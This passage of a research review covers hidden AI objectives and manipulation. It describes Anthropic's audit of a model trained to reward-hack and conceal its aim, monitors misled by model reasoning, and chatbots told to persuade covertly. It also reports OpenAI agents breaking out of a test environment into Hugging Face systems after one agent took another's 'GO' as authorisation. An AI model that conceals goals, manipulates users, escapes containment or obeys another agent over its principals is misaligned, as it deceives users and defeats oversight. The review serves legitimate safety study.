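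Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally penalising this written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), several times. It praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, and notes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. An outside observer therefore needs to know how a model was trained before deciding how far to trust its reasoning, but developers rarely publish enough detail about this.

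Even untouched reasoning can mislead its readers. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of another model's actions. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test does not give the number of records or explain the decline. Persuasive excuses in the reasoning might explain it. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

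### Asking, and searching

One could also ask the model what it is trying to achieve, which works if it has no reason to hide the answer. But a reward-seeking model has a reason to give whatever answer it expects to score best, usually that it wants to help its users.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where it does not belong. The researchers then rewarded the Claude model for exploiting some of these biases. It also exploited others for which it had never been rewarded, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to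 reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams of researchers who did not know about the training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model:

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internal workings and its training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Conversation with the model only | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The second group had only one team, so its failure could have been bad luck, but that team was in the same position as almost everyone who uses a commercial AI system.

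Marks and colleagues did find a way to uncover the model's hidden objective through conversation. They had trained the model to conceal it when speaking as the assistant, but a language model can also write the user's side of a dialogue. When they had it write the user's lines, it would list the biases it had learned about. This method requires more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows, and a developer who knew about it could train the model not to respond this way.

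The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one respect. The hidden objective came from documents that described it in plain English, and teams with the training data could find them by searching. If a model had picked up reward-seeking from millions of scored answers, as o3 may have done, there might be no such document. An investigator would have to look inside the model, or create a conflict between its possible goals and watch what it does.

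## How well do people and AI systems notice a hidden goal?

Most people who use a chatbot have to judge its aim from a conversation or two, usually while thinking about something else, because they cannot retrain it, search its training data or change its incentives. Recent experiments have measured how often they succeed and whether telling them the aim helps.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In every version, a randomly chosen fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

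| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

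After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who had were asked which books the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants suspected anything, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average detection score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% suspected something, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. So most people who failed the test had never become suspicious, and those who did become suspicious usually identified sponsored books correctly.

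So few people were suspicious probably because the chatbot's behavior looked normal within a single conversation. It praised some books warmly and was cool about others, as an honest bookseller might after hearing what a customer likes. The difference would show only across many customers, because the books this chatbot favored were picked at random. Salvi and colleagues compared the conversations and found that descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and that the chatbot tied these books to the reader's own tastes far more often. It attached most of its caveats to the other books. Demonstrably false praise was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books, so a shopper who checked the facts would rarely have detected the bias.

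Conversations were most likely to end in the choice of a sponsored book when the models gave the most caveats about rival books and described those books most curtly. This is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics, but it fits the earlier pattern of persuaders who select and slant information more than they lie.

Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, halving its effect above the 20% baseline. The secretive chatbot described the unsponsored books more fully and appealed less often to the reader's tastes. Like the reviewer who publishes an occasional failure, it gave up some influence to look impartial.

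Participants did not seem to feel cheated at first. When offered a dollar instead of their book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five groups. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by one point in the search group.

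### What a chatbot is and what it is for

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the problem by requiring disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require them to disclose the system's objective.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers gave the model the most effective persuasion prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, which instructed it to argue from facts and not to reveal its goal. They never told it which disclosure a participant had seen, so it behaved the same way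 towards everyone.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, and said that the chatbot would not admit to any of this. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

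| Disclosure | Average increase in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| "AI-generated", plus aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. They learned nothing from it, since 98% of the group without a label also knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of the people in that group, 29.5% falsely remembered a label.

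This is what one would expect from the *persuasion knowledge model*, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In this model, people reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them and see the tactic behind it. A disclosure should therefore help if it reveals an intention they had not recognised, and do little otherwise. Participants who knew the chatbot's instructions were more aware of the attempt to persuade them than those who saw only the label (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale). They also argued back more in their heads, but were no angrier. In the chats, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in either of the other groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about the self-reported reactions only after measuring opinions, so they cannot prove that these reactions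 caused the smaller change in opinion.

About a fifth of the third group did not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who did.

A persuader may be right, so a smaller change of opinion is not necessarily better. The study could not establish whether participants discounted the chatbot too much or too little, because there is no correct level of support for a policy to use as a benchmark. People might discount a health ministry with good evidence as much as a lobbyist with bad evidence.

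Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever makes it. Participants who saw the campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has a reason to publish milder instructions than the ones it uses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Why disclosure worked in one study and not the other

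The book shoppers also saw a warning, and every promoted book was labelled, yet more than half still chose a promoted book. The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's effect only from 41 percentage points above the 20% baseline to 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise, but the data are hard to reconcile with the effect being halved, as it was in the political study. That would have been a reduction of about 21 points, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is 15. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot two weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group of people.

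The most plausible explanation is that the two disclosures gave participants different information. The shoppers learned which products the chatbot would promote, but not that it would talk down the alternatives. The political participants could read the chatbot's tactics before it used them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the shoppers noticed a book was sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments. The models sometimes made the connection harder to see by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

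This may also explain why the labelled group's detection score was only 35.1%. The survey asked about bias or steering, so a participant who saw the labels but considered them ordinary advertising could truthfully say she noticed no bias, and would score zero.

The shoppers also had less reason to resist, since a reader loses little by taking the sponsored book if several would suit her about equally well. A voter who changes her mind about taxes has more at stake and may have an opinion to defend. But having an opinion to defend can't fully explain the difference, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure provoked more anger or counterarguing in people who had opposed the policy from the start. An experiment that showed shoppers the chatbot's full instructions would help to separate these explanations.

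Telling people about a tactic can also change what they think of a persuader more than it changes the persuader's effect. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupils. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After they were told, the difference was 0.33 points. The study found no clear sign that the data's influence on their opinions also shrank. However, everyone was told halfway through, so fatigue could explain the lower ratings, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a change in the effect on opinions.

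### The same claim, true or false

Suspicion of a speaker can affect whether people call his statement true, even when they already know the facts. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) showed this in two studies with 1,181 Americans, reported in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*.

In the second study, participants read 24 short cases. In one, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports that 500 did. Some participants read that he wanted to inform the public accurately, and others that he wanted to inflate the politician's popularity. The odds that a participant would call the report true were about 13 times as high when the intention was to inform. For example, if 80% of participants called the figure true when he wanted to inform (odds of 4 to 1), about 24% would call the same figure true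 when he wanted to inflate the politician's popularity (odds of 4 to 13).

Participants were also more willing to call 500 true than 499, even though 499 is closer to the real number, presumably because a round number looks like an estimate. This effect was smaller and did not appear in three preliminary studies.

The first study used real scientific findings and invented news reports that were technically true but slanted towards one American party. Participants who thought an outlet meant to mislead were more likely to call its report false, with a correlation of −0.56 between the two answers. The researchers did not manipulate those suspicions, so this part of the evidence is weaker. They also expect intentions to matter only for claims that are neither exact nor badly wrong, so a journalist's good intentions would not lead people to call a report of 5,000 people at the rally true.

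These results are a problem for anyone who infers a speaker's objective by counting his false statements. If the people checking the statements already distrust him, they will mark more of them false, and the count will seem to confirm their distrust. An observer can reduce the risk by hiding the speaker's identity from the checkers, or by asking them how far each figure is from the truth instead of whether it is true. AI systems could learn the same habit in training, as Handley-Miner and colleagues point out, because developers often use people's judgements to teach models what counts as accurate.

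### AI systems as listeners

AI systems increasingly read advertisements, reviews and messages on someone's behalf, so they also need to be vigilant about communicators' motives. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have this vigilance.

In the simplest experiment, a model made an estimate and then saw another player's number, which was either advice or an answer the model had secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved less towards advice than towards observed answers, as people do. When the models reasoned in writing first, they moved further towards the other player's number in every condition, and much further than people had.

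The second experiment gave models the same recommendations that researchers had used to test people's vigilance. These came from different advisers with different bonuses. Each model rated how much it trusted each adviser, how attractive each bonus was and how good the recommended product would be. Wu and colleagues then calculated what an ideal listener with the same trust and bonus ratings would conclude about the product, and correlated this with the model's own product rating.

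For the third experiment, they replaced the invented scenarios with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. They also tried adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The figures below for the YouTube segments average four versions of the prompt:

| Model | Invented scenarios | YouTube segments | YouTube segments, with reminder |
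|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

One model discounted a stranger's paid recommendation almost perfectly in a two-line story but hardly at all in a real advertisement. When given a reminder, the models generally did better on the shortest advertisements than on the longest, which suggests that the additional material in the longer ones distracted them.

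Some of the fall may come from the test itself. Every YouTube channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than in a story where the bonus was sometimes zero, and correlations shrink when there is little variation. The measure also reflects only whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether the model judged the products correctly, since nobody had measured their quality.

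Reasoning models did worse than the best non-reasoning models in the invented scenarios. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had correlations of about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, so in the second role it didn't take into account who was speaking or why. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

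### Agents that take bad advice

Newer models still have this problem. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, tasks in which a mistake would have serious consequences. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best offer from online listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent suggestions. Depending on its instructions, it tried either to help the model doing the task or to mislead it.

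Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

When Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the adviser's recommended actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The agents usually seemed able to tell good advice from bad when asked, but did not make the comparison unprompted. The book shoppers had a similar difficulty.

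The paper recounts an incident from OpenAI's reports that shows how this can happen outside a designed test of advice. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first took this as authorisation and ran the code, apparently without checking whether the other agent had the authority to give it.

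*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) proposes a rule for such cases. It separates appeals to the source, such as claimed expertise, the number of people who agree or repetition, from grounds that the agent can check. Under this rule, an appeal to the source should carry no weight if the agent can't verify it and the speaker has no record of reliability. This is slightly stricter than Bayes' rule, under which a claim of expertise is some evidence if experts make it more often than impostors do. But anyone can type "I am a doctor", so an agent that gives much weight to such claims is easy to steer.

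Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a *vigilance harness*, keeps the advice away from the agent while it decides. One copy of the model extracts the recommended action, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The approximate success rates were:

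| Precaution | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

An agent that ignored every adviser would succeed 71% of the time in both columns. The harness protected the agents mostly by making them disregard advice. It removed 17 of the 20 percentage points that good advice had added, although the paper presents it as a way to keep that benefit.

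The formula behind it explains why. The harness keeps a number λ for its trust in the adviser and another, τ, for how well the agent does alone. When the adviser and the agent disagree, it follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ. If v is the rating of the recommended action, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the adviser means well as

P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)],

and trust then moves part of the way towards it:

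new λ = λ + ½ · |v| · (P − λ).

Suppose trust (λ) starts at 0.5 and the agent succeeds 70% of the time alone. After a positive rating v, the new λ is 0.5 + v²/4. Typical helpful advice, rated 0.54, raises trust to only 0.57, so the agent keeps its own choice. The adviser could overrule the agent only with a rating of about 0.9. Shopping and code repair involved a single decision, so trust had no time to build. The adviser would have more influence in a long task, or over an agent with a low τ, which has more to gain from help and is less able to check it.
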